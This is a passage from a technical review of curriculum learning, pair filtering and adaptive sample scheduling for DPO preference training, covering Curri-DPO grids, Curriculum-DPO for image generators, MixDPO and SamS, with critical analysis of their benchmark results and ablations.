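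The pooled baseline is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe it as adding data without structure, and it scored lower than ordinary DPO, which suggests that extra pairs in random order can hurt performance. But the nine cells also contain about 64,000 pairs in total, roughly one per prompt, so this curriculum, unlike Curri-DPO, doesn't depend on a larger dataset.

Weighting each pair by its reward difference is a soft form of selection, since it reduces the influence of pairs whose responses have similar rewards without changing the training order. Weighting raised the LC win rate by 1.3 points over ordinary DPO, while sorting by distinguishability, a similar score, raised it by 3.5 points, so a developer choosing between the two would do better to sort. The study did not test weighting and sorting together.

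The differences among the best paths are small. On OpenAssistant, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two sum-based paths swapped ranks, with LC win rates of 30.5% and 29.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that prompt complexity is a more reliable guide when human labels are noisy. But gaps of 0.6 and 0.9 points are about the size of the variation between seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance. The adaptive path beat the best fixed one by 0.5 points on UltraFeedback and 0.3 on OpenAssistant.

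The main result held in several variations. When the reward model ArmoRM replaced GPT-4 as the judge of distinguishability, the LC win rate on UltraFeedback was 34.6% instead of 35.1%. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the LC win rate was 40.1% with ordinary DPO, 42.5% with the one-dimensional curriculum and 45.8% with the grid, although this test did not include a random curriculum. Human annotators compared answers to 300 prompts and preferred the grid model in 58% of comparisons and ordinary DPO in 27%.

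### Grid settings, less data and flipped labels

Li and colleagues varied one setting at a time on UltraFeedback, using the sum-based path that puts clearer pairs first. Their chosen settings gave 41.2% on Arena-Hard.

| Change | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid | 39.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 40.3 |
| More frequent renewal of the reference (threshold 0.03) | 40.1 |
| Less frequent renewal (threshold 0.10) | 39.2 |
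| No overlap between stages | 39.8 |
| More overlap (40%) | 40.8 |

Every variant beat the one-dimensional curriculum, which scored 38.5%. The timing of the reference model's renewals still changed scores by up to two points, so some of the gain may depend on the interaction between training order and renewal. A curriculum with a fixed reference model would show how much, but the ablations don't include one.

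Another experiment changed the amount of data. The scores are from MT-Bench.

| Share of the data | Ordinary DPO | Grid curriculum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.65 | 8.02 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 7.88 | 8.25 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 8.05 | 8.41 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 8.15 | 8.48 | 0.33 |

The curriculum gained nearly the same amount at each dataset size. With half the data, the formula for the combined effect gives 8.25 − 7.88 − 8.48 + 8.15 = 0.04, which is smaller than the variation between seeds. This isn't a test of filtering, because Li and colleagues describe no rule for choosing the subsets, which were presumably random.

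When Li and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random, ordinary DPO lost 0.47 points on MT-Bench and the grid curriculum lost 0.30. They say that the curriculum provides "natural noise filtering", but flipping a label doesn't change either of the measures that place a pair in the grid. The prompt and the absolute score difference stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so a flipped pair stays in the same cell, and some flipped pairs come in the first stage. Something else must explain why the curriculum was more robust in this test.

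### Image generators and the minimum distance

*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru et al., 2024) applied the idea to text-to-image models, which turn random noise into a picture. Diffusion models do this in many steps and consistency models in a few. A preference pair consists of two images for the same prompt.

A reward model first ranks M images for each prompt. Two images that are far apart in the ranking form an easy pair, and two that are close together form a hard one. The pairs then go into B batches, where a batch is a whole difficulty level and not the small group of examples in a single update. A pair whose images have ranks i and j, with i ahead of j, belongs to batch k if

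$$\frac{(M-1)(B-k)}{B} < j-i \le \frac{(M-1)(B-k+1)}{B}$$

With 11 images and five batches, for example, the 55 possible pairs divide as follows.

| Batch | Rank distance | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 to 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 1 to 2 | 19 |

Training starts with batch 1 and adds the later batches one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. It samples pairs at random from all the batches added so far.

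In *Curriculum-DPO++*, the extended version of the work, Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) trained for 400 iterations after adding each of the first four batches, then for the remaining 8,400 of 10,000 iterations with all five. The model therefore trained on the full pool in random order for 84% of the run. In the example with 11 images, the three easiest pairs would make up about 11% of draws under this schedule, compared with 5% in an ordinary shuffled run.

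Apart from this extra repetition of easy pairs, the curriculum and baseline runs were well matched. They used the same number of iterations, a constant learning rate, and a fixed reference model.

But Croitoru and colleagues also filter the pairs. They ignore any pair whose two images differ by less than a set minimum, because such pairs are ambiguous and could teach the generator the reward model's biases. In the algorithm as printed, the last batch extends down to a rank distance of zero, so it excludes only exact ties. The stricter limit presumably applied to the difference in reward scores. The experiments used that difference instead of rank distance to choose pairs, because the scores were unevenly distributed.

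The minimum distance selects pairs by explicit margin within the curriculum. Wibisono and colleagues, among others, found that pairs with large explicit margins train better models even without a curriculum, so the minimum could account for part of the gain. The ablations in the main paper don't separate the effect of the minimum from that of the curriculum. They vary β, the number of batches, the iterations per batch and the number of images per prompt, but none of them shuffles the pairs above the minimum or runs the curriculum without it. If ordinary DPO used no minimum, the published comparison has two of the four runs needed to measure a combined effect, the one with neither the minimum nor the curriculum and the one with both.

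Curriculum DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO in all 12 comparisons on the paper's first two datasets, across two models and three goals. These are the results for the consistency model on the first dataset, averaged over three runs.

| Goal | Before training | DPO | Curriculum DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between image and prompt | 0.724 | 0.750 | 0.755 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.05 | 6.47 | 6.64 |
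| Predicted human preference | 0.291 | 0.299 | 0.324 |

The curriculum improved predicted human preference about four times as much as DPO did, but the two were close on matching the prompt. The reward models that ranked the training images also scored the results, so these numbers partly measure how well the generator learned to score highly on a particular reward model. Human judges in the 2024 paper's study also preferred the curriculum's images most often.

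*Curriculum-DPO++* adds a curriculum for the model. Training begins with few trainable layers and small LoRA matrices, and the number of layers and the size of the matrices increase as training moves to harder pairs. Croitoru and colleagues were mainly concerned that a large model could overfit the easy pairs at the start. They tested the two additions separately and together on one aesthetic task. Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models could use harder pairs also makes it plausible that capacity and difficulty should rise together.

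| | Fixed layers | Growing layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed matrix size | 5.706 | 5.802 |
| Growing matrix size | 5.740 | 5.880 |

The combined gain is slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains, with a combined effect of about +0.04. This complete four-run design tests two ways of increasing capacity, not selection and order.

A further variant needs no reward model. It creates the rejected image by masking part of the prompt's numerical representation, and lowers the masked share from 90% to 10% over the run, so the rejected image becomes less obviously wrong and the pairs get harder. On the first dataset, the score for how well images match their prompts rose from 0.680 to 0.746 for the diffusion model but fell slightly, from 0.724 to 0.722, for the consistency model. Croitoru and colleagues compared these runs with the models before this training, not with training on the same pairs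 in random order, so the gains can't be credited to the curriculum.

### Null results and the missing reversed run

Training from hard pairs to easy ones would help show why these curricula work. If the model benefits from seeing pairs of similar difficulty together, the reversed order should also beat a shuffled run. If the benefit comes from keeping hard pairs out of the early updates, the reversed order should do worse. In Li and colleagues' experiments, every difficulty-based fixed path begins with the easiest cell, and the main experiments on images have no reversed schedule either. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found that hard-to-easy order didn't help, but they tested earlier neural networks with a different loss.

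Some tests of ordering have found almost no gain. Sorting by prompt complexity alone raised the length-controlled (LC) win rate over ordinary DPO by 0.7 points on UltraFeedback and 0.6 on OpenAssistant, about the same as the variation between seeds.

The grid kept the difficult pairs, whereas Gao and colleagues filtered them out before comparing sorted with shuffled data, so the grid's gain of about seven points does not necessarily contradict their result. Both results fit the idea that order, like a filter, works mainly by limiting the effect of difficult pairs. The learning rate also fits this idea. Li and colleagues used cosine decay, and if one schedule covered the whole run, the last of the nine cells trained at only about 1% of the peak rate. The random curriculum used the same decay but spread the difficult pairs across all the stages.

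The studies also differ in which pairs they count as difficult. A high validation loss often means that a pair contradicts the rest of the dataset, whereas the hardest cell of the grid contains complex prompts with responses of similar quality. Pairs in that cell may be worth learning late in training, and removing them could lose some of the gain. Li and colleagues did not test dropping the hardest cells and shuffling the rest, so we can't tell from their results whether a filter would have done as well as the curriculum.

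## Sorting the pairs and changing the loss for hard ones: MixDPO

Selective DPO drops the hard pairs, and the grid curriculum of Li and colleagues trains on them last with the same loss as the rest. MixDPO also trains on them last, but it switches from DPO to SFT on the chosen response once it reaches pairs whose responses have nearly equal ratings. Pang and colleagues, who introduced MixDPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that these pairs are bad for DPO but still contain answers worth learning. In their ablation, they compare three treatments of the same hard pairs after the same sorted run, so the results bear on whether filtering adds anything to sorting.

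### Two losses and one threshold

MixDPO sorts the pairs by rating difference d, from largest to smallest. The loss on each pair depends on whether d reaches a threshold τ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(m) & \text{if } d \ge \tau \\ -\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) & \text{if } d < \tau \end{cases}$$

The upper line is the DPO loss and the lower line is the SFT loss. The SFT update raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. It uses no reference model, so it does not limit drift, and its weight does not shrink as the margin grows.

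The default threshold is 0.5. Pang and colleagues report about 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs below it in one place and 7,387 in another, which is 10 to 12% of the dataset. The ratings in their examples come in half points, so a difference below 0.5 would be a tie, and the five hardest pairs they print are all ties. In one, both responses use the word "infuse" in a sentence and differ only in whether "into" or "to" follows.

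Tied ratings give no reason to call either response the chosen one, so DPO would push the model towards one of two equally good answers more or less at random, whereas SFT would train it on a decent answer. Pang and colleagues also ran DPO on 2,000 tied pairs alone. Llama-3-8B's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both responses had high ratings, and to 7.6% when both had low ones. Mistral-7B's rose slightly, from 1.2% to between 1.9% and 2.4%.

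These results agree with the study's comparison of three subsets of 5,000 pairs, in which DPO did worst on the pairs with the smallest rating differences.

Ratings come with the dataset, so MixDPO needs no extra computation to measure difficulty. Pang and colleagues estimate that computing validation losses for Selective DPO takes 20 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 40 minutes for training on the full dataset. The 20-minute figure must exclude training the six scoring models, which would take about two hours at the same speed.

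### Likelihood displacement

Pang and colleagues attribute the harm from small-margin pairs to likelihood displacement. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-probability ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. Suppose β = 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 20, and that of the rejected response falls by 60. The margin is then 0.1 × (−20 + 60) = 4, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the chosen response is now almost 500 million times less probable than before.

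The lost probability has to go to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which named the phenomenon, calls it benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, but it can also be catastrophic. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely, and training it to refuse unsafe requests can shift probability from the preferred refusals to answers that comply.

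Similar responses are a likely cause. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell sharply after DPO, and traced this to the way developers build preference datasets. In one of its examples, the two responses differ only in whether they introduce a character called Dan as the protagonist. An update that lowers the probability of one such response tends to lower the other's too. In another example, both responses are the single word "Female", so the two gradients cancel and DPO has no effect.

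Training on one pair can also affect responses in other pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of responses with a similar meaning, while unrelated responses hardly changed. Over a whole dataset, updates from different pairs interfere, so a chosen response can lose probability because it resembles a rejected response in another pair.

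Rating difference is a doubtful way to find the pairs that cause this, because two answers can be equally good without being alike. Pang and colleagues measured the distance between the two responses in each pair using an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. Pairs with smaller rating differences tended to have responses that were further apart. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that the embedding model may be the cause. If the measurement is right, the pairs that MixDPO moves to SFT are not especially similar.

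They also compared MixDPO with methods meant to prevent displacement. DPOP adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model, and Cal-DPO calibrates the implicit rewards. The CHES score, from *Unintentional Unalignment*, uses the model's internal representations to estimate which pairs will cause displacement, so that a filter can remove them. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-8B, in per cent.

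| Method | LC | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| DPOP | 4.53 | 4.04 |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56 | 7.45 |
| DPO plus an SFT loss on every pair | 4.25 | 8.45 |
| CHES filter, keeping 90% | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| CHES filter, keeping 50% | 6.16 | 11.93 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 |

Pang and colleagues read this as evidence that MixDPO handles displacement better than its rivals. But every method aimed directly at displacement scored below ordinary DPO, which we would not expect if displacement were DPO's main problem. Better tuning might have helped some of them, but *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* claims only competitive practical performance for its displacement-resistant loss, along with stronger theoretical guarantees than DPO's. MixDPO's gain may have more to do with the arbitrary labels of tied pairs than with displacement.

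### DPO, SFT or nothing for the hardest pairs

The ablation on Llama-3-8B starts from one DPO run on the easy pairs, sorted by rating difference, and finishes it in three ways:

- continue through the hard pairs with DPO, which makes an ordinary curriculum;
- stop, which drops the hard pairs;
- train on the hard pairs with SFT, which is MixDPO.

Pang and colleagues report that sorting the data and changing the loss each improved alignment on its own. Training on the hard pairs with SFT at the end gave a notably higher length-controlled win rate than dropping them, without substantially lowering the raw win rate. This suggests that the hard pairs were worth keeping for SFT, though not for DPO.

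This design has an advantage over most comparisons of complete methods because all three runs share the same model until the hard pairs begin. The first two runs, all pairs sorted and the selected subset sorted, are also two of the four needed to measure the combined effect. Ordinary DPO supplies the third, all pairs shuffled. The fourth, the selected subset shuffled, is missing, so we can't tell whether removing the tied pairs would have helped just as much without the curriculum.

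The comparison between ordinary DPO and sorted DPO may also not isolate the effect of sorting. For the baselines in their main comparison, Pang and colleagues used models that the SimPO developers had trained and released. If the ablation uses the same DPO model, it differs from the sorted run in its training settings as well as its order.

The learning rate complicates the comparison between SFT and DPO on the hard pairs. If the default cosine decay covered the whole run, the rate would be below 4% of its peak when the hard pairs began, and those pairs, the last 12% of the run, would account for only about 0.3% of the total step size. The choice of loss would then hardly matter. Since the reported difference is notable, the SFT stage may well have its own schedule. If so, it takes larger steps on the hard pairs than the DPO run does, and the comparison changes both the learning rate and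 the loss.

### Results on three benchmarks

For the main comparison, Pang and colleagues trained SFT versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback for one pass and used GPT-4.1 as the judge on every benchmark. They report two win rates for Arena-Hard.

| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73 | 10.19 | 4.82 | 3.9 / 7.8 |
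| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 5.94 | 20.4 / 31.2 |
| SimPO | 6.77 | 14.04 | 6.09 | 20.2 / 32.5 |
| Selective DPO | 8.85 | 30.43 | 5.82 | 20.5 / 32.1 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 6.17 | 16.6 / 26.3 |

| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.39 | 1.24 | 4.53 | 3.0 / 5.1 |
| DPO | 5.14 | 4.72 | 5.14 | 10.0 / 15.0 |
| SimPO | 4.30 | 5.47 | 5.34 | 11.2 / 19.5 |
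| Selective DPO | 3.91 | 5.47 | 4.98 | 10.2 / 16.6 |
| MixDPO | 7.67 | 6.71 | 5.55 | 10.2 / 20.5 |

MixDPO had the highest LC win rate for both models, 5.1 points above DPO for Llama and 2.5 for Mistral. AlpacaEval's standard errors for DPO and MixDPO were between 0.7 and 1.3 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the Llama gain. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

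Llama's raw win rate more than doubled, but it is 22 points higher than its length-controlled win rate. The gap for DPO is 7 points, so much of the raw gain probably comes from longer answers.

For Llama on Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 3.8 points below DPO on one win rate and 4.9 below on the other. It also scored below SimPO and Selective DPO. These results contradict Pang and colleagues' claim that MixDPO consistently outperforms the baselines across all three benchmarks.

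Three further tests gave these LC win rates.

| Setting | DPO | SimPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.38 | 2.28 | 3.12 | 3.45 |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla data | 2.90 | 7.07 | 3.59 | 9.23 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's data | 19.53 | 24.68 | 3.25 | 29.47 |

MixDPO's lead over Selective DPO for Qwen is too small to mean much. In the other two settings, MixDPO beat the runner-up by 2.2 and 4.8 points, which makes it less likely that the original Llama result was due to chance. The same procedure also improved IPO, a variant of DPO with a different preference loss.

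### How much depends on the threshold

The results for Llama-3-8B changed sharply when Pang and colleagues raised the threshold, replaced the rating difference with other measures of difficulty, or swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth.

| Version | LC | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Default, τ = 0.5 | 14.42 | 36.65 |
| τ = 1 | 6.48 | 25.47 |
| τ = 1.5 | 3.80 | 2.61 |
| Reward model margin | 7.05 | 27.95 |
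| Embedding distance | 8.75 | 19.13 |
| Hardest two tenths swapped | 8.72 | 30.31 |

Ordinary DPO scored 9.37%, so only the default version beat it on LC win rate. On raw win rate, all but one did.

A threshold of 1 moves about 18,700 pairs to SFT, and a threshold of 1.5 moves about 30,700, half the dataset. At 1.5, the LC win rate falls back to almost exactly its level before preference training, and the raw win rate ends well below its own earlier level. Raising the threshold removes pairs from DPO and lengthens the SFT stage that follows, so either or both changes could be responsible for the drop.

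The SFT stage probably causes much of the damage. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama on all the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with SFT alone, its LC win rate fell from 3.73% to 0.27%. They suggest that the chosen responses are good enough for comparisons but not for imitation. A short period of SFT at the end apparently helped, but a long one undid what the model had learned from DPO.

This makes the threshold τ hard to carry over to new data. The best value was the lowest one tested, and it may work because it happens to pick out ties. Reward model scores almost never tie, so a developer who uses them has to find a new threshold, and one that is too high does worse than plain DPO. Pang and colleagues also measured the effect of τ on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark with the largest reported gains, so those gains may be somewhat overstated.

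The swap applied DPO to the hardest tenth of the pairs and SFT to the next tenth, leaving the amount of SFT unchanged. The LC win rate fell by 5.7 points, so the choice of pairs for SFT matters as well as the number. Pang and colleagues present the result as robustness to noisy ratings because it is still comparable to the baselines, but the method lost its whole advantage over DPO. The drop does support their claim that the hardest pairs in particular should stay out of the preference loss.

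The two runs with other difficulty measures are weaker evidence because they used a learning rate of 1e-7, a tenth of the rate in the default run. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sorting by reward scores gave an LC win rate of 29.0%, nearly the same as the 29.5% from sorting by GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The low score for reward margins in the table may therefore be due more to the learning rate than to the measure.

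### Why Selective DPO does poorly here

Gao and colleagues reported that Selective DPO beat DPO on LC win rate by 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. In the rerun by Pang and colleagues, it lost to DPO on both models. One reason for caution in comparing these results is that Gao and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo. The DPO and SimPO rows in the two studies seem to describe the same released models, so comparing them shows how changing the judge affects the scores.

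| LC win rate | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 15.1 | 5.14 |
| Mistral, SimPO | 21.5 | 4.30 |
| Mistral, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 3.91 |
| Llama, DPO | 18.2 | 9.37 |
| Llama, SimPO | 22.0 | 6.77 |
| Llama, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 8.85 |

For both models, SimPO ranked above DPO under the older judge and below it under the newer one. Selective DPO's ranking could have reversed in the same way, even if the rerun reproduced the method perfectly.

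The rerun reproduced the gain in raw win rate with Llama but not with Mistral. With Llama, Selective DPO's raw lead over DPO was 9.8 points in the original study and 13.7 in the rerun, so only the length-controlled gain vanished. With Mistral, the raw lead shrank from 16.4 points to 0.8.

Tuning may have contributed to this. Pang and colleagues chose MixDPO's learning rate for each model by comparing AlpacaEval scores. On the Argilla data they tried five learning rates for every method, and for Qwen they used Gao and colleagues' rate. Selective DPO beat DPO on LC win rate in both those settings.

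Pang and colleagues took the validation losses for their analysis from Gao and colleagues, who had computed them for Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. This is reasonable for the main comparison, because the base models and the dataset match.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it would not be, because SimPO's data for that model pairs UltraFeedback prompts with new responses, and a validation loss computed on the old responses is weak evidence about the new pairs. But a bad ranking can't explain a win rate of 3.25%. At worst, it would make the filter keep a random half of the data, and DPO on a random half should score close to DPO on all of it.

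Training appears to have made the model worse. *AlphaDPO* (2024) reports LC win rates of 24.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without preference training and 40.2% with DPO. If GPT-4.1 lowers both scores in the same proportion, the untrained model would score about 12% in this study. Selective DPO's raw win rate was 1.12%. A failed run, perhaps from an unsuitable learning rate or a formatting error, is a more likely explanation than filtering, so the 3.25% should not count as evidence against filtering.

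### Dropping hard pairs or changing their loss

Switching to an SFT loss suits some hard pairs better than others. If both responses are good and their ratings tie, SFT trains on an answer that a filter would discard. If the pair is mislabelled, dropping it is better, because SFT would train the model on the worse response, such as the irrelevant description of Alaska in the Argilla data.

Keeping the hard pairs may also protect skills that are lost when those pairs are filtered out. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Mistral scored 38.5% before preference training, 30.5% after DPO, 28.5% after Selective DPO and 38.5% after MixDPO. All the GSM8K scores in the study are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 problems and a standard error of more than three points. The ten-point gap between MixDPO and Selective DPO is still fairly large, but for Llama the gap was only 1.5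 points.

There is less reason to keep hard prompts than hard pairs. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* reports that training on the hardest quarter of prompts worked less well than training on the same number of easier ones, although the gap closed when the model was capable enough.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* also changes the loss for only some of the pairs, those for which the reference model prefers the rejected response. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 50 lower than the rejected one, and training narrows the gap to 20. With β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (−20 + 50) = 3, so DPO cuts the pair's weight to 0.05, although the model still prefers the rejected response. The proposed loss keeps training the model to prefer the chosen response in these pairs, whereas MixDPO would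 stop comparing the two responses. The right choice depends on whether the label can be trusted. If one response is clearly better and the model has not yet learned to prefer it, the pair should get more DPO training, but if the responses are tied, it should get none.

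## Adding adaptive scheduling to a filtered dataset: SamS

With Selective DPO and MixDPO, the developer decides how to treat each pair before training begins. SamS instead uses a small network during training to choose half of each batch for the model to learn from. The SamS paper also tests the method on data already filtered by Selective DPO, and it reports all four scores needed to calculate a combined effect. This appears to be the only direct test of such a combination for DPO.

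*Adaptive Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for choosing pairs during training. A pair's difficulty changes as the model learns, so a score computed in advance can go out of date. Preference data also contain wrong labels, which can destabilise training. An earlier version, presented at NeurIPS 2025, has a slightly different title.

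### One training step

SamS adds a second network, the scheduler, to an ordinary DPO run. In the main experiments, each step goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws 64 pairs and runs the language model on all of them. This gives each pair's DPO loss and its hidden states, the vectors of numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next.
2. The losses on the new pairs give a measure of how well the previous step's choice worked, and the trainer updates the scheduler with it.
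3. The scheduler predicts a value for each of the 64 new pairs from its hidden states.
4. The 32 pairs with the highest predictions go into the DPO update. The other 32 do not change the language model.

The hidden states are too large for the scheduler to use directly, so SamS averages them over all the tokens of a pair, which leaves one vector per layer. A small text encoder processes these vectors from the first layer to the last, like the words of a sentence, and compresses them into a single vector. This vector depends on the language model's current weights as well as on the text, so it changes during training. Huang and colleagues train the encoder beforehand and freeze it during DPO.

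Two more networks turn the vector into a prediction. The exploitation network f^S predicts the pair's reward, a measure of its usefulness. The exploration network f^{S′} takes the internal activations of the first network and predicts its error. The pair's score is

$$\hat r = f^{S} + \lambda f^{S'}$$

where λ sets the weight of the second network. The design comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and learns what each one pays only by playing it. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never find a better one, so bandit algorithms also try less familiar options. In SamS, each pair in the batch corresponds to a machine.

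The exploration network learns to predict the observed reward minus the reward predicted by f^S. If f^S predicts 0.60 and the observed reward is 0.52, the target is −0.08, so the exploration network can lower a score as well as raise it. With λ = 1, a perfect exploration network would correct every error f^S makes. It therefore works more like an error correction than a bonus for unfamiliar pairs. It seems to help, since removing it in an experiment with a smaller model lowered accuracy on test pairs from 67% to 65%, while ordinary DPO reached 64%.

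### The batch-level and sample-level rewards

The scheduler learns from a reward with two parts. The batch-level part measures whether the DPO loss fell after the update. Let S_t be the sum of e^loss over the 64 pairs of batch t, just before the model trains on that batch. Then

$$r^B_t = \frac{S_t - S_{t+1}}{\max(S_t,\, S_{t+1})}$$

The loss is −log σ(m), so e^loss = 1 + e^(−m), and a pair with a margin of 0 adds 2 to the sum. If every pair in one batch has a margin of 0 and every pair in the next has a margin of 0.5, the sums are 128 and about 103, and the reward is 25/128, or about 0.20.

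This formula uses the loss on batch t + 1, which the trainer computes anyway at the start of the next step. SamS therefore updates the scheduler one step late, and computing the reward requires no extra passes through the language model. Each update also includes stored batches from earlier in the run to keep the scheduler from overfitting to the latest batch.

The batch-level reward is a noisy measure of progress, because the two batches contain different pairs and one may be harder. The exponential makes this worse, because a pair with a margin of −4 adds about 56 to the sum, as much as 28 pairs with a margin of zero. The batch after one with such a pair will usually be easier, so the reward will be high whichever pairs the scheduler chose. Over many steps, this could train the scheduler to favour very hard pairs.

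The sample-level part differs from pair to pair:

$$r^S = g(m) + 1 - g\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right)$$

The function g rescales its input to between 0 and 1. The first term is high when the current model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one by a wide margin, which should steer selection away from ambiguous and mislabelled pairs. The rest is high when the model gives the chosen response a low probability. A pair scores well if its label is clear but the model is unlikely to generate the chosen response.

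The final reward combines the two parts, with γ between 0 and 1 setting the balance:

$$r = \gamma\,\sigma(r^B) + (1-\gamma)\,\sigma(r^S)$$

The margin term is closely related to the filter in Selective DPO. In a single pass, SamS computes each margin before the model has trained on that pair, so this term favours the same pairs as a low validation loss would, except that the model is still changing. The term for improbable responses has no counterpart in Selective DPO. As written, it uses the log-probability of the whole response, which falls with every extra token, so it also favours pairs with long chosen responses.

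SamS may not need a trained scheduler. All 64 pairs in a batch share the same batch-level reward, so their ranking depends only on the sample-level reward, r^S. The trainer can calculate r^S for every pair before choosing, because it depends only on log-probabilities that the DPO loss already requires. Taking the 32 pairs with the highest r^S would therefore match the choices of a scheduler that predicted every reward perfectly.

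The scheduler can improve on this simple rule only if it learns, over many batches, which kinds of pairs tend to precede a fall in the loss. That is hard to learn when the 32 pairs chosen from each batch share a single reward. The ablations test the fraction of each batch to keep and the exploration network, but not the simple rule, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the scheduler.

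### Choosing within batches

SamS keeps 32 pairs from every batch, even if most of the batch is poor. It does not order the dataset, so it can't save a hard pair for later in the run, as a curriculum would.

If the scores never changed, the result would be almost the same as filtering the dataset in advance. A random batch of 64 contains 32 pairs from the better half of the dataset on average, with a standard deviation of 4. When a batch contains fewer than 32, SamS fills the remaining places from the worse half. These make up about 1.6 of its 32 choices per batch on average, so a filter with the same scores would keep about 95% of the pairs SamS chooses. Most of any difference between SamS and such a filter must come from changes in the scores during training.

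Unlike a filter, SamS also leaves the number of updates unchanged, because it keeps every batch but trains on only half the pairs in each.

### Results against DPO and a random half

Huang and colleagues tested SamS on three instruction-tuned models. Each model wrote its own responses to the UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model, either PairRM or the stronger ArmoRM, picked the pairs. They also ran ordinary DPO and a version of it that trained on a random 32 of the 64 pairs in each batch. The scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent.

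| Model and labels | DPO, LC | Random half, LC | SamS, LC | DPO, raw | Random half, raw | SamS, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PairRM | 26.8 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 40.3 | 37.5 | 42.2 | 37.9 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 48.2 | 46.0 | 51.5 | 47.5 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 70.4 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 67.1 |

The random half is a good control because it has as many updates as SamS and as many pairs in each update. SamS beat it by 4.7 to 8.4 points on LC win rate. The paper's text gives the range as 5.5 to 8.4, which leaves out the two smallest gains. The difference between two scores at this level has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the agreement across four settings is stronger evidence than any one result.

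The gains over ordinary DPO are smaller, at 6.8, 1.9, 3.3 and, for Gemma, only 0.4 points. Training on a random half of the pairs lowered the LC win rate by 1.6 to 4.3 points compared with using every pair, and SamS has to make up this loss before it can improve on DPO.

For Mistral, the raw win rate was 11.3 points higher than with DPO, but the LC win rate was only 6.8 points higher. Longer answers probably account for part of the raw gain, as we might expect from a reward that favours long chosen responses. The other three settings don't show this pattern clearly.

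Another weakness of the comparison with ordinary DPO is that Huang and colleagues seem to have copied baseline scores from *SimPO* (2024) instead of training the models again. For Mistral and for Llama with PairRM labels, the scores for DPO and every other baseline that the two studies share are identical. If so, differences in code or settings could account for some of the gain over DPO. The random-half baseline presumably comes from the same code as SamS, since *SimPO* has no such run.

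The comparison omits SimPO's own scores. With the PairRM data, *SimPO* reports an LC win rate of 44.7% for Llama (2.5 points above SamS) and 32.1% for Mistral (1.5 points below). Huang and colleagues' claim that SamS has the highest scores on every metric holds only among the methods they list.

### Flipped labels

Huang and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, for several passes on each of two human preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and SHP. They measured how often the model's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs in the same order as the labels. SamS raised this accuracy from 64.3% to 67.1% on Anthropic-HH and from 67.6% to 70.0% on SHP. Gains were similar with KTO, a loss that uses separate good and bad responses instead of pairs. The Anthropic-HH test set has 8,552 pairs, so the 2.8-point gain there is much too large to be sampling error in the test pairs.

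Huang and colleagues say they achieved these gains with half of the training data. But SamS can leave a pair out in one pass and use it in the next, so the model may have trained on well over half of the pairs by the end.

SamS also reduced likelihood displacement. On Anthropic-HH, the average log-probability of the chosen response after training was −176 with SamS and −205 with ordinary DPO. Part of the difference may come from DPO's weighting. DPO gives small weights to pairs with large margins, so selecting those pairs could keep the model closer to its starting point.

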